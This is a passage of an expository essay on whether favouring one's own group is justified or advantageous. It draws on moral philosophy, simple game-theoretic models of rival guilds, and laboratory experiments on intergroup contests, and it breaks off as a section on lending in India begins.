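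Whether a group-favouring rule or a fairness norm prevails probably depends on how easily people can see the group labels and how much each side stands to lose if they fail to agree. To judge whether a division is fair, people need a standard for weighing one person's gains against another's. Binmore argues that this standard comes from their culture and, in the long run, shifts until the fairness norm recommends roughly what the two sides would have got by bargaining without it. If Clara has fewer alternatives than guild members do, people may come to regard her smaller share as fair.

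## Does a group's advantage justify treating outsiders worse?

People may come to regard Clara's smaller share as fair, but that doesn't show that it is. Members of Ada's guild could instead defend it by telling Clara that the guild does better when they favour one another.

### The argument from advantage

Written out, their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Members have reason to want their group to succeed.
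2. The group is more likely to succeed if its members favour one another.
3. Therefore, members have reason to favour one another.

The first premise is usually true of people who share in the success. The second is true in the contest for the charter but false for the guild that appoints a careless member as scaffolding inspector. It is also false for Montrey and Shultz's simulated people, who all lost out when they stopped helping outsiders.

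The conclusion doesn't quite follow either. If Ben is selfish, he has reason to want his guildmates to be loyal, but he does better by idling. Ben has a reason to favour the guild only if he cares about the others, thinks he owes them his share of the work, or fears a penalty.

Even if the conclusion holds, having a reason to do something does not make it permissible. A burglar has a reason to steal, because stealing brings in money, but that does not make the theft permissible. To show that Ada may favour Ben, the guild must also show that nobody else has a claim strong enough to forbid it. To show that she ought to favour him, it must show that she owes it to him, perhaps because she promised or because she got her own job under the same rule. Neither claim depends on how much the guild gains.

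Clara can object to the first addition because Ada is filling a post on behalf of the people who will live in the houses, and her obligation to the guild doesn't entitle her to give away something that isn't hers. Clara would have little to complain about if Ada were giving Ben her own savings. The rival guild could use the same argument to exclude Ada. The argument gives each side a reason to do what the other has reason to resist, so they can't use it to decide what both should accept.

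### When everyone looks after their own

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked what happens when everybody succeeds in giving priority to their own people. In one of his examples, two strangers who can't communicate each have four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. Whatever the other parent does, each ends up with one more surviving child by saving their own. If both do so, two children survive, whereas six would have survived if both had saved the other's children.

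Parfit calls this an each-we dilemma. Each person does what best achieves the aims that their moral theory gives them, but together they achieve those aims less well than they could have. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma is the selfish version. Parfit argues that replacing selfishness with devotion to one's children, clients or fellow citizens doesn't remove the problem, because it comes from giving some people priority, whoever they are. In the charter contest, for example, two loyal guilds leave all their members with 25 instead of 43.75.

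Self-interest can be defended even if it would be bad for everyone to follow it, because it is a theory of what is rational for one person. Parfit thinks that morality lacks this defence, because most people take it to answer the question "How should we all act?" He compared three theories: self-interest, the view that everyone should bring about the best outcomes, and the common-sense morality of special duties. According to the summary in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?* (Adams, 1989), each theory defeats itself in some way, but only common-sense morality fails in its own terms.

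A defender of special duties could reply that neglecting one's own children is wrong, however well it turns out. Parfit answers that this assumes what is in dispute. Parents have these duties partly because it matters what happens to children, so if following a rule leaves every parent's children worse off, that should count against the rule.

His remedy is narrower than impartiality. People should drop the priority only where, if everyone gave it, everyone's own people would be worse off. If some won't cooperate, each person should still hold back when at least k others will, where k is roughly the number needed for those who hold back to do better for their own people than if nobody had. That number can be high. When three four-member guilds compete for the charter, all three have to hold back. If only two do, their members can expect about 8.6 each, less than the 11.1 they would get if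 all three were fully loyal.

Parfit also thinks that common-sense morality nearly recommends this remedy. If the two parents could talk, each could do best for their own children by promising to save the other's, on condition that the other promised the same. So each-we dilemmas show that people who hold partial rules have reason, by their own standards, to agree on limits, but they don't refute those rules.

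He doesn't want parents to love their children less in order to keep such agreements, and accepts that people will sometimes die because of this love. He is stricter with governments, which he thinks should be able to set aside their priority for citizens when all citizens would benefit. A guild seems more like a government than a parent here, since few people need to love their guild so much that they couldn't honour a treaty.

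Parfit's argument fails, however, where one side gains from partiality even when everyone practises it. In the town where Ada's guild controls 80 of the 100 posts, her guildmates average 1.6 posts each when both guilds favour their own, but would average only 1 if all the guild members shared the posts equally, so the argument gives them no reason to change. Parfit saw this limit, and noted that rich people with bodyguards would lose little in a world where nobody helped strangers. Two evenly matched guilds could also agree to open their posts to each other and still refuse Clara.

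### Is a guild more like a family or a race?

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler defends partiality without appealing to advantage. He argues that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means seeing it as a source of special responsibilities. Someone who helped a friend only when nobody else needed the help more would hardly count as a friend. Ada might then owe Ben something because of their relationship, even if the guild gained nothing.

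This supports "ought" better than the argument from advantage does, but Clara can still raise an objection that Scheffler takes seriously. People in a close group already benefit from belonging to it. If they also get priority when something scarce is shared out, people without such a group are disadvantaged twice.

*Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism* illustrates the conflict with a person, A, who must divide scarce resources between B, with whom A has a special relationship, and C, who is needier. Equal concern for everyone is a reason to favour C, but A also has a special responsibility to B. One way to reduce the conflict is to settle first what each person is entitled to, then let people be partial with their own share. A could then spend her wages on B, but would still have to give C a job that C was entitled to.

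We also need to know which relationships justify favouritism. In *The justification of national partiality*, Thomas Hurka notes that most people approve of favouring one's family and condemn favouring one's race, and asks whether favouring one's nation is more like the first or the second. He argues that partiality is appropriate among people with a history of doing good together. By that test, a guild whose members have trained each other's apprentices and supported each other's widows has some claim to their loyalty. The Klee group has none, because its members have done nothing together, even though they may favour one another just as readily.

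Many of the ties that hold groups together don't clearly justify favouring insiders. McMahan's *The Limits of National Partiality* lists a common territory, ethnic origin, language, religion, culture and set of political institutions among the ties that may bind a nation. Shared institutions may reflect what people have done for one another, but shared ancestry and nearness alone don't. A writer for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, points out that an employer shouldn't prefer a job applicant for living in the same neighbourhood.

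A real relationship may also justify partiality in some matters and not in others. In *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, Davis (2021) starts from the common belief that people may favour colleagues and fellow union members as well as their families. Davis argues that some relationships, including shared nationality, give reasons for partiality only in certain contexts or for certain goods. Guild membership could work the same way. Ben might have first claim on Ada's help when he is learning to lay a roof, but no special claim to a foreman's job that affects other people's safety.

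### Partiality as a division of labour

Robert Goodin (1988) argues in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* that special duties are mostly general duties that have been shared out. If hundreds of people on a beach saw a swimmer drowning and all dived in, they would get in each other's way. It is better to appoint a lifeguard, who then has a special duty to the swimmer although the swimmer is nothing special to her. Similarly, hospital patients do better when each is assigned a doctor than when every doctor divides their time equally among all the patients. On this view, states look after their own citizens because that is a sensible way to make sure everyone is looked after.

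Goodin contrasts this with the idea that a country is a club for mutual benefit, which is close to how Yamagishi saw groups. If countries worked that way, foreign workers who contribute for years would get full membership, and citizens born with severe disabilities, who may never contribute as much as they receive, would get nothing. Countries often do the opposite in both cases, and most people think they are right to support the disabled citizens. So anyone who defends favouritism by mutual advantage has trouble explaining what a group owes some of its own members.

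He also shows that putting one's own people first needn't mean treating outsiders worse in every respect. Under customary international law, a state may conscript its own citizens but not foreigners. It may dam a river wholly inside its borders to the disadvantage of citizens downstream, but it may not dam a river that crosses the border to the disadvantage of foreigners. States owe more help to insiders, but in some ways they must be more careful about harming outsiders. That distinction is hard to apply to the charter, because every unit Ada spends to help her guild also lowers the other guild's chance.

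Goodin's defence justifies less favouritism than a competing group would want. A lifeguard who watches one beach has no reason to outdo the lifeguard on the next, and the 200 that two loyal guilds spend on petitions would be wasted. Assigning responsibility is also not always enough. Goodin thinks a defendant is better served by one particular lawyer, but Parfit points out that when two prisoners' lawyers face the prisoner's dilemma on their clients' behalf, both clients do worse if each lawyer puts their own client first than if neither does.

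The scheme also fails if it leaves someone out. Goodin says people need back-up responsibilities for when the person assigned to a task doesn't do it. If the town relies on guilds to look after its builders, Clara's lack of a guild gives both guilds a reason to help her.

### Loyalty that benefits the customer

The economist David Hugh-Jones argues that groups need loyalty to get anything done. In *On the idea that group loyalty is a primitive holdover*, he imagines two firms selling slightly different databases. One potential customer in a hundred needs a database. The right one is worth $3 million to that customer and the wrong one $2 million, and the seller's firm makes $500,000 on each sale. The firms can't monitor their salespeople, so they depend on goodwill.

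Selfish salespeople won't bother to do the work. Impartial ones will, but they recommend the rival's database to half of the customers who need one. Suppose each visit to a potential customer costs the firm $4,000. A loyal salesperson brings in $5,000 per visit on average and an impartial one $2,500, so the firm can afford to hire only the loyal one. Some customers then get the less suitable database, but it is still worth $2 million more to them than having none.

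This is a better defence than the argument from the group's advantage, because the outsiders gain too. A customer who understood the arrangement could accept it if the alternative were having no salespeople.

But it may not be the only alternative. If both firms hired impartial salespeople, each would lose half of its own salesperson's customers and gain half of the other's. Both would make the same profit as with loyal salespeople, and customers would gain an average of $30,000 per visit instead of $25,000. However, either firm could then dismiss its salesperson and rely on the other's referrals, which is another each-we dilemma. A commission would solve it. If each firm paid the other $400,000 for every customer referred, an impartial salesperson would bring in $4,500 per visit, enough to cover the cost.

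Hugh-Jones considers whether the firms should merge instead, and replies that we wouldn't need groups in a world where one organisation was best. That is fair, but it doesn't apply to a commission, which leaves both firms in place. His defence is strongest where groups can't make or enforce such contracts.

Hugh-Jones extends the argument to nations. During the Covid pandemic, rich countries vaccinated their own young people before older people in poorer countries. He accepts that vaccinating 50-year-olds in India would almost certainly have saved more lives than vaccinating 30-year-olds in Britain, but notes that few internationalists objected, which suggests that they too expect governments to put citizens first. This case is very different from the database one, though, because a customer with the second-best database still has something useful, while a 50-year-old in India whose vaccine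 went to someone else has no protection from it.

### "Enlightened tribalism"

Faria, Anomaly and Willy (2024), in *Enlightened Tribalism*, go further than Hugh-Jones. They want leaders to put their own group first, to trade and keep the peace with others where both sides gain, and to treat most rival groups as adversaries rather than enemies. They describe this as a middle course between blind tribalism, which provokes needless wars, and a universalism that neglects one's own people.

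They also argue that people can't love everyone equally, and that many find meaning in a particular family, faith or people. This seems right, and most impartialists would accept it. But people can have such attachments and still give Clara a fair hearing.

Faria and colleagues also argue from evolution that cosmopolitan values can't last, because groups that are generous without return eventually lose out to groups that help others only when it pays. The models in earlier sections don't support so general a prediction. Favouritism spreads only under some conditions, and the cooperators who survive in Ispolatov and colleagues' model are also generous to neighbouring groups. Even if the prediction were true, it wouldn't show that favouritism is right, since free-riding also lasts.

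Faria and colleagues also doubt that all people have equal basic moral status, because people differ in the abilities on which moral worth might rest. They think groups can still adopt equality as a principle where it doesn't put them at a serious disadvantage, and they base duties to outsiders on the need to cooperate for mutual gain. This gives little protection to outsiders who have nothing to offer. When reciprocity fails, the best Faria and colleagues expect is "enlightened and civilizing dominance" by the stronger side. Abilities differ inside groups too, so the same doubt would also undermine the equal status of a group's own weaker members.

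They let people define their tribe however they like, but also link cooperation to genetic similarity. That makes Hurka's question more pressing, because they need to explain how favouring people of similar descent differs from the racial partiality that most people condemn.

One objection to the case for in-group favouritism is that leaders could abuse it. Some proponents reply that people can misuse any theory, and that Nazi Germany's tribalism left the country smaller, occupied and divided. That is true, but the persecution would have been just as wrong if Germany had won the war.

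### When rivals can accept restraint

Each guild needs a reason to keep an agreement with the other. If the council awards the charter only once, either guild gains by breaking its word, but if the charter comes up every year, each can keep the agreement for as long as the other does.

Each member gets 43.75 a year from the contest if both guilds hold back, 64 in a year when only their own guild fights hard, and 25 a year once both do. Let d be the weight a guild gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, so a guild with d = 0.9 values 10 next year as much as 9 now. The weight is lower if members are impatient or if there may not be another contest.

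By breaking the agreement, a guild gains 20.25 per member at once and then loses 18.75 in every later year. Those later losses are worth 18.75 × d ÷ (1 − d) today, so restraint holds if

d ≥ (64 − 43.75) ÷ (64 − 25) ≈ 0.52

Guilds that expect to meet every year can easily satisfy this condition, but the threshold depends on the terms of the agreement and whether a breach surprises the rival. If it does, the guild that breaks the agreement gets only 56.25 that year, and the threshold falls to 0.40. A more ambitious agreement, in which nobody petitions at all, gives everyone 50, but breaking it brings almost 100, so the threshold rises to about 0.67.

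These thresholds also apply only if the guilds never forgive. If they return to restraint after one year of fighting, the punishment is always too weak, because the 18.75 lost next year is less than the 20.25 gained now. Two years of fighting are enough if d is at least 0.65, and three if it is at least 0.57. Lasting retaliation deters best, but it does great harm if one side has merely mistaken the other's intentions. *Cycles of Conflict* models groups whose distrust leads each to treat the other's aggression as proof of hostility. In the model, the fighting eventually stops when someone tries a friendly act again, but the cycle can then restart.

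### Punishing one's own side

Mistakes do less damage if a whole group isn't held responsible for one person's conduct. Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, start from the observation that peace between ethnic groups is far more common than large-scale violence. In their model, people meet members of their own group and another group, and can cooperate or cheat. They know a lot about individuals in their own group but much less about those in the other.

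Cooperation between the groups can last in two ways. In what Fearon and Laitin call a spiral equilibrium, people stay honest because they fear that one person's cheating would lead to retaliation between the groups. Under in-group policing, the victim's group ignores the offence because it expects the offender's own group to find and punish him. Ignoring the offence makes sense only if that expectation is correct.

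Punishing a cheat within his own guild can do much less harm than having the two guilds refuse to help each other. Suppose each guild has 50 members, everyone meets one member of the other guild each week, and helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other person 3. If Ben cheats an outsider and the guilds refuse each other for a week, 50 pairs lose 4 points each, or 200 in total. If one of Ben's guildmates instead refuses him once while he helps as usual, Ben loses 3 points and the guildmate gains 1, a total loss of 2. Ben gained only 1 point by cheating, so this punishment deters him if he values a point at the next meeting at more than a third of a point now.

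In Yamagishi's account, favouritism is advantageous because news about people spreads mainly within the group. In-group policing relies on the same fact. A guild that can exclude members for letting down other members can also exclude them for cheating outsiders.

It is less certain that members will punish their own for mistreating outsiders. The bystanders in Papua New Guinea punished much less when the victim belonged to the other clan, and the groupmates in Harris and colleagues' experiment punished people only for favouring the group too little. But neither experiment allowed a dispute to spread, and in Fearon and Laitin's model, policing is worthwhile because the group could otherwise lose the other group's cooperation. They report that examples of both equilibria exist, and that formal and informal institutions usually contain disputes before they spread.

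Both arrangements work badly for someone who belongs to no group. If Clara cheats a guild member, she has no guild to punish her, so guild members have less reason to trust her. If a guild member cheats Clara, his guild loses little by ignoring it, because nobody will retaliate on her behalf. A court that heard complaints from anyone would protect her better than either guild's discipline would.

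## What happens when people compete in groups in the laboratory?

The models in earlier sections either assume how loyal people are or predict how loyal they would become. Experimenters can sort volunteers into rival groups, pay them according to what everyone does, and measure how much each person gives up for their own group. They can also test whether having a rival reduces free-riding and whether it makes the group's members richer.

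### A dilemma inside a dilemma

The psychologist Gary Bornstein devised one of the standard games, the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, in 1992. It usually has two groups of three, and each person decides whether to keep or contribute each of their tokens. Suppose everyone has 10 tokens. A token is worth 2 to a person who keeps it. A contributed token gives 1 to each member of the contributor's group, including the contributor, and takes 1 from each member of the other group. The table shows what each person gets if everyone in a group does the same thing, with Ada's group first.

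| | Other group keeps | Other group contributes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada's group keeps** | 20, 20 | −10, 30 |
| **Ada's group contributes** | 30, −10 | 0, 0 |

Ada loses 1 on every token she contributes, whatever anyone else does. But if all three members of her group contribute everything, each ends up 10 better off than if they had all kept their tokens, whatever the other group does. Goren and Bornstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma among the members of each group, combined with another between the two groups. The six people together do best if nobody contributes.

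Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef compared this game with one that was equally unprofitable for contributors but had no rival group. According to a student presentation by Dengler and Mahl, people contributed almost twice as often when they had a rival. The rival must therefore have changed something other than the contributor's own payoff.

The increase may not last. In *Experimental study of repeated team-games*, Bornstein, Winter and Goren had people play both games for 40 rounds. Players with a rival contributed more at first, but contributions fell over time and the difference disappeared. Bornstein and colleagues think people gradually learned how the game worked. The decline could also be due to people who are willing to help at first but stop when they see others free-riding.

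The game doesn't show whether people contribute out of loyalty, spite or both. With the numbers above, contributing a token changes a person's utility by 2a + 3s − 1, because two groupmates gain 1 each and three outsiders lose 1 each. A person with no spite contributes if a is above one half, and a person with no loyalty contributes if s is above one third.

### Helping one's group without harming the other

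In 2008 Nir Halevy, Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv added a harmless way to contribute. Players can still pay into a pool that helps their group and hurts the other, or they can pay into one that costs them the same and helps their group by the same amount but doesn't affect the other. A token in the harmless pool changes utility by 2a − 1 and a token in the harmful pool by 2a − 1 + 3s, so anyone willing to contribute should use the harmful pool only if s is positive. If all six people put everything into the harmless pool, each gets 30.

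De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues (2022), in *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict*, count more than 20 independent experiments with this game in the United States, Europe and the Middle East. People consistently contributed to the harmless pool, while their contributions to the harmful one were smaller and varied more. So a good deal of the apparent aggression in Bornstein's original game probably came from people who wanted to help their group and had no harmless way to do it.

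But some people harm another group even when this brings their own group no extra benefit. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, describe an experiment by Cacault and colleagues in which people harmed a group that could not retaliate, although they could have helped their own group just as much without doing so. They also report that people in an experiment by Ori Weisel were reluctant to harm a group they had previously had the chance to help.

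Fear also seems to matter. De Dreu and colleagues cite experiments in which people did more harm when the other group was better able to hurt theirs, and other experiments in which people struck first more out of fear than spite. If fear does matter, a positive s measured in a threatening situation may partly reflect self-defence, and could fall if the threat went away.

People may also harm outsiders without any ill will. *Intergroup Conflict as a By-Product of Parochial Prosociality* describes experiments with 132 and 210 participants in which players could support different funds for their own group, some of which imposed costs on the other group. Some players chose a harmful fund because it paid their group more or shared the benefits more equally. Suppose the harmful pool in the game above gave each insider 1.5 per token instead of 1. Someone with a = 0.5 and a little goodwill towards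 outsiders (s = −0.1) would then prefer it, because the extra benefit to the group adds 1 to their utility and the harm to outsiders subtracts only 0.3. The harmed groups tended to retaliate, which can start a damaging cycle.

### Spending far more than selfish people would

Other experimenters have run contests like the one for the charter in the laboratory. In *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (2007, published in a journal in 2010), Abbink, Brandts and colleagues had groups of four compete for a prize. Each group's chance of winning equaled its share of the total spending. Two groups of selfish members should each spend a quarter of what the prize is worth to one member.

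*Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) reviews this experiment and the many that followed it. Groups spent up to five times the selfish prediction, and very few members free-rode. When Abbink and colleagues let members punish free-riders in their own group, groups spent up to nine times the selfish prediction. The table shows what such spending would mean for the two guilds if both spent the same and members shared the cost equally.

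| | Spending per guild | Expected payoff per member |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish prediction** | 25 | 43.75 |
| **Both guilds fully loyal** | 100 | 25 |
| **Five times the selfish prediction** | 125 | 18.75 |
| **Nine times the selfish prediction** | 225 | −6.25 |

When groups spend nine times the selfish prediction, everyone would be better off if the council burned the charter before the contest began. This is one of the highest figures, and groups overspent less in the typical experiment. But in almost every experiment that Sheremeta reviews, they spent significantly more than the selfish prediction.

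Loyalty alone can't easily explain the highest figures. In Konrad and Morath's formula, a group of four spends 1 + 3a + 4s times the selfish amount, where a is loyalty and s is spite, so full loyalty without spite gives four times the selfish amount. To spend five times that amount, people would have to care more about each groupmate than about themselves, or combine full loyalty with a spite of 0.25. To spend nine times, they would need full loyalty and a spite of 1.25, which means they would be willing to give up 1 to make a stranger lose 0.8.

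Sheremeta offers several other explanations. People may enjoy winning for its own sake, make mistakes, or want to finish ahead of others. All of these could also apply to people competing alone, and in 30 experiments on contests between individuals the median overspending was 72 percent. Groups overspend by much more, so being in a group seems to increase overspending. Loyalty and spite are the obvious explanations for the increase, but Sheremeta thinks the evidence doesn't yet distinguish their effects from those of the other explanations.

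Punishment within groups makes the conflict between them worse because it reduces free-riding. In a study by Sääksvuori and colleagues, groups that could punish their own members outperformed groups that couldn't. A group therefore has reason to adopt punishment whatever its rival does, but when both groups adopt it, they can both end up poorer. Letting members talk among themselves has a similar effect. Cason and colleagues found that groups consistently chose to communicate internally, even though this led to lower payoffs. In some experiments, however, communication between the groups reduced the conflict or could even end it.

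Laboratory experiments also cast doubt on the group size paradox. Kugler and colleagues had three people compete against five for a prize of 150. If the winners split it equally, selfish members of the smaller group should spend 7.8 each and selfish members of the larger group 2.8, which would give the smaller group a 63 percent chance of winning. But the larger group was more likely to win, as it was in every experiment on group size that Sheremeta reviews. Hu and Treich's model predicts this result if members care even modestly about one another.

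### When the effort produces something

Groups can also compete by doing useful work. In 1993 Ido Erev, Bornstein and Rachely Galili ran an experiment in an orange grove, where some people were paid for the oranges they picked themselves. Others received an equal share of what their group earned, which gives each person a reason to let the others pick. A third set could win a bonus if their group picked more than another group. Sheremeta reports that output was 35 percent higher with competition between groups. Output also tended to rise over time with competition and to fall in the other two arrangements.

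In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, contributions fell over 40 rounds. The pickers may have kept going because they could see one another working, or because a bonus is a clearer goal than an abstract pool. They earned more for their group, but they were not necessarily better off, because they also did more work in the sun, which the count of oranges leaves out.

Money games avoid that difficulty because players' costs and gains are in the same currency. In the four-person common pot from the first section, players who start with 20 points each end with 20 if nobody contributes and 40 if everybody contributes everything. Now suppose two such groups compete, and each member of the group that contributes less pays a penalty of 5 points. Members of a group that contributes almost everything and still loses end with about 35 points each, much more than they would have had without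 the competition. In an experiment that Mikael Puurtinen and Tapio Mappes published in 2009, the less cooperative group paid a penalty. Sheremeta cites it among the studies in which competition between groups helped to overcome free-riding.

Competition can therefore make people richer when their effort creates something, as in the common pot, but not when it only moves a prize from one group to the other, as in the contest for the charter.

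Competition between groups may increase cooperation within them even without a prize. When Tan and Bolle only ranked groups against each other, members still cooperated more. Later experiments got similar results by telling groups how they had done compared with others. Since the groups couldn't take anything from each other, they gained this cooperation without spending resources on fighting each other.

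But a prize can also divert effort from something better. In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) put people into two artificial groups of four and gave each person 5 units. Each person could keep a unit, put it into a fund that paid 0.5 to each member of their own group, or put it into a shared fund that paid 0.5 to each of the eight people. If everyone did the same thing, each person would get 5 by keeping their units, 10 by using the group funds and 20 by using the shared fund. A bonus for the group with the larger group fund made people favour their own group more, although contributing to the shared fund cost them no more and helped twice as many people.

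### Loyalty and parochialism, measured separately

The games so far show what people do, but we have to guess at the weights behind it. Böhm and colleagues measured the weights first and then tested whether they predicted behaviour. Their α is the a used here, and their γ is −s.

Each participant made six choices dividing money between themselves and another person, which show how much they care about others compared with themselves. They also made six choices between an insider and an outsider, which show how the weights on the two compare but not how large either weight is. In this second set, someone with a = 0.5 and s = −0.3 should make the same choices as someone with a = 0.1 and s = −0.06, because both value an outsider's gain at the same fraction of an insider's. Böhm and colleagues call the first measure altruism and the second parochialism. Both sets of choices are needed to recover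 the two weights.

| Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **156 German students of business or engineering** | The same people two weeks apart | Both measures fairly stable |
| **193 fans of Dortmund or Schalke** | Choices in the intergroup prisoner's dilemma | Altruism and parochialism both predicted contributions |
| **425 American Democrats and Republicans** | The game with an added harmless pool | Both predicted who used each pool |
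| **111 Nyangatom men in Ethiopia** | Men near a hostile border and men living far from it | More altruism near the border, no difference in parochialism |
| **236 Americans** | The pair of groups each person saw as most in conflict and the pair they saw as least | More parochialism in the conflict, no difference in altruism |

Böhm and colleagues wanted to test two assumptions in models of parochial altruism. They say most scholars no longer find the genetic version of Choi and Bowles's model plausible, so they read the model as describing how preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations.

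The first assumption is that altruism and parochialism are separate traits. In the German and American samples, the correlation between caring about others and treating the two groups equally was between 0.43 and 0.62, so each measure accounts for roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the variation in the other. Among the Nyangatom in Ethiopia, there was no correlation. Böhm and colleagues conclude that the traits are separable, which seems fair, but the direction of the correlation fits the models poorly. Outside Ethiopia, more generous people were generally less parochial, so strongly parochial altruists were rarer than they would be if the traits were unrelated.

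The other assumption, that both traits help to explain who takes part in conflict, holds up better. It held for the football fans, as the first section mentioned. Among the Democrats and Republicans, generous people who were parochial used the harmful pool more, while generous people who treated both groups alike used the harmless one more.

Still, these traits explain only a small part of what people did. Together with age and gender, they accounted for 12 percent of the variation in the fans' contributions and 4 percent of the variation in the partisans' contributions to the harmful pool. For the harmless pool, the two traits alone accounted for 21 percent. Players' expectations of one another, which Böhm and colleagues didn't measure, may explain some of the rest.

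### Does conflict change people?

Choi and Bowles's model also predicts that populations become both more altruistic and more parochial during long periods of conflict. Experimenters can't create such conflicts, so Böhm and colleagues tested this by comparing people who were already living with different amounts of conflict.

The Nyangatom live near Ethiopia's borders with Kenya and South Sudan, and those near the Kenyan border often fight neighbouring peoples over livestock. One account records nine raids and 15 deaths there in the 18 months before the study, and none in the interior. Of the men near the border, 54 percent reported that they had fought in the previous six months, compared with 16 percent in the interior. As predicted, the border men were more generous to an unknown Nyangatom than the interior men were, by 0.4 standard deviations. Contrary to the prediction, they were no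 more parochial towards a hostile group.

Parochialism may have had little room to vary, since 100 of the 111 men fell into the same weakly parochial class. Böhm and colleagues suggest that men in the interior may have seen the conflict as just as intense, even though they fought less. We also don't know that raids made the border men generous, because generous men may be more willing to go on raids, and families may differ in where they choose to live.

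The last study looked at perceived conflict instead. Americans chose their side in five pairs of groups, such as Christians and Muslims or meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters, and rated the conflict in each pair. They then divided money in the pairs they had rated highest and lowest. They were slightly more parochial in the high-conflict pair, by 0.14 standard deviations, but about equally altruistic in both. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 56 percent of people would have been more parochial in the high-conflict pair.

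This matters for the models even though it's small. Choi and Bowles's simulated people are either hostile to all outsiders or tolerant of them all, but the Americans seem to have felt differently about each out-group. Hannes Rusch and Isabel Thielmann, two of the researchers, note in the Max Planck Society's *How group loyalty and helpfulness determine our conflict behavior* (2025) that a person could dislike people of another nationality and feel warmly towards people of another religion. A more realistic model would need a separate s for each rival, and each s would have to change as the conflict does.

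Other evidence suggests that conflict doesn't always bring insiders closer. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann describe a field study in Northern Ireland by Silva and Mace, who found that people gave less to charities of all kinds, including those of their own community, during an outbreak of violence. In Böhm and colleagues' samples, people with less exposure to violence were also generally more altruistic.

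### Fighting insiders harder

Romano and colleagues found that people competing one against one competed harder against members of their own group than against outsiders, the reverse of what the researchers expected. In their game, an attacker and a defender each have 10 units and choose how many to spend without seeing the other's choice. Whatever they spend is lost. If the attacker spends more than the defender, the attacker takes everything the defender has left. If the attacker spends 5 and the defender 4, the attacker ends up with 11 and the defender with nothing. If both spend 4, each keeps 6.

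They ran the game online with 12,863 people from 51 countries, who knew at most which country their opponent came from. People spent more against compatriots than against foreigners or people of unknown nationality, both when attacking and when defending, so they earned less when they met a compatriot. The difference in spending went in the same direction in every country. Across this and three smaller studies, it averaged 0.18 standard deviations, a little over half the size of the favouritism that Balliet and colleagues found in cooperation. People were also less aggressive towards opponents from countries further away.

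The result was weaker in Kenya, where 552 people from four communities played against members of their own and other communities. They spent more on defence against insiders, but not clearly more on attack. A history of violence between the communities, such as that between the Luo and Kikuyu, made no difference.

The same people can treat insiders generously in one game and harshly in another. In a British sample, participants also played a trust game, in which one player sends money that is tripled and the other decides how much to return. They sent and returned more to compatriots than to foreigners, but also spent more on attacking compatriots in the contest. How much a person favoured compatriots in the trust game was almost unrelated to how harshly they treated them in the contest.

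No single pair of weights can describe this. Someone with a greater than −s should send more to insiders and attack them less, because an insider's loss bothers them more than an outsider's. Romano and colleagues found that people were harsher to compatriots when they saw them as competitors for scarce resources, which helps explain the pattern. Ada probably competes with her guildmates for foremen's posts much more often than with builders in a distant town. The imitation version of the island model produced ill will between neighbours for a similar reason.

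The finding doesn't contradict the contests between groups, because attacking a foreigner in Romano and colleagues' main game brought nothing to the attacker's compatriots. But it does mean we can't infer that someone who is loyal in a contest with outsiders will be gentle with insiders when the spoils are divided. In the experiment with artificial groups, participants could also pay to reduce other people's earnings. When the other person had earned less than they had, participants were harsher on insiders than on outsiders. When the other person had earned more, they were harsher on outsiders.

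People treated insiders and outsiders differently only in how much they spent. They were no more likely to leave an insider alone, or to start a fight with one, than an outsider. When they could choose an opponent for a contest at estimating numbers of dots, they showed no preference for political insiders or outsiders. Most of the groups were also very large and anonymous, and Romano and colleagues caution against assuming that the results hold for friends, families or small communities.

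### Small stakes and assigned groups

People in these experiments risk very little money. In Romano and colleagues' contest, the 10 units were worth ten minutes' pay at the average wage. Only 140 of the 425 Democrats and Republicans received a bonus for their decisions, which averaged $2.23. The Nyangatom participants earned about $2.

Small stakes make overspending in contests especially hard to interpret. Suppose each person enjoys winning as much as receiving £1. If the prize is worth £1 to each of them, this pleasure doubles what they are playing for, and selfish groups will spend twice as much as predicted. If the prize is worth £1,000 to each, the pleasure adds only 0.1%. The effect of loyalty would not shrink in this way if people give a groupmate's gain the same weight whether it is £1 or £1,000. An experiment with one size of prize can't separate the pleasure of winning from loyalty,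 so we shouldn't expect groups to overspend by the same multiple when they compete for land or a building contract.

The evidence that a rival group at first increases contributions, or that punishment increases spending, comes from comparing two versions of a game with the same stakes. It is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much people would spend outside the laboratory.

Assigning people to groups at random has a similar advantage. Loyal people can't choose one group and selfish people another, so any difference between the versions comes from the game. But assigned groups, like the Klee and Kandinsky groups, lack a guild's shared history. Football fans and party supporters have some shared history, but they weren't assigned to their sides, and the fans who answer an invitation to a study may not be typical.

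The choices a game offers also limit what players can reveal about their preferences. In Bornstein's original game, people could help their own group only by hurting the other. When Halevy and colleagues added a way to help without hurting, many players no longer looked hostile. Böhm and colleagues point out that their conflict games gave players no way to cooperate with the other side. Players who would have preferred to trade with their rivals could only keep their tokens or spend them on their own group.

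## Where does favouring one's own group pay in real economies and societies?

In a laboratory contest, the experimenter decides how much each side can win. In real economies, favouritism sometimes leads to a loan or a trading voyage that would not have happened otherwise, and sometimes only moves a job or a contract from an outsider to an insider. Who gains and who loses depends mostly on which of these happens.

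### Lending to one's own group

In *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes*, Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2016) studied how group membership affects a lender's ability to tell who will repay, using data from a large state-owned bank in India. Their records covered almost three million borrowers over five years and included the religion and caste of borrowers and branch heads. Two people counted as members of the same group if they shared a minority religion or, among Hindus, an official caste category. The bank regularly moved officers between branches, so the researchers could compare lending to a group under a branch head from that group with lending to it under an outsider.

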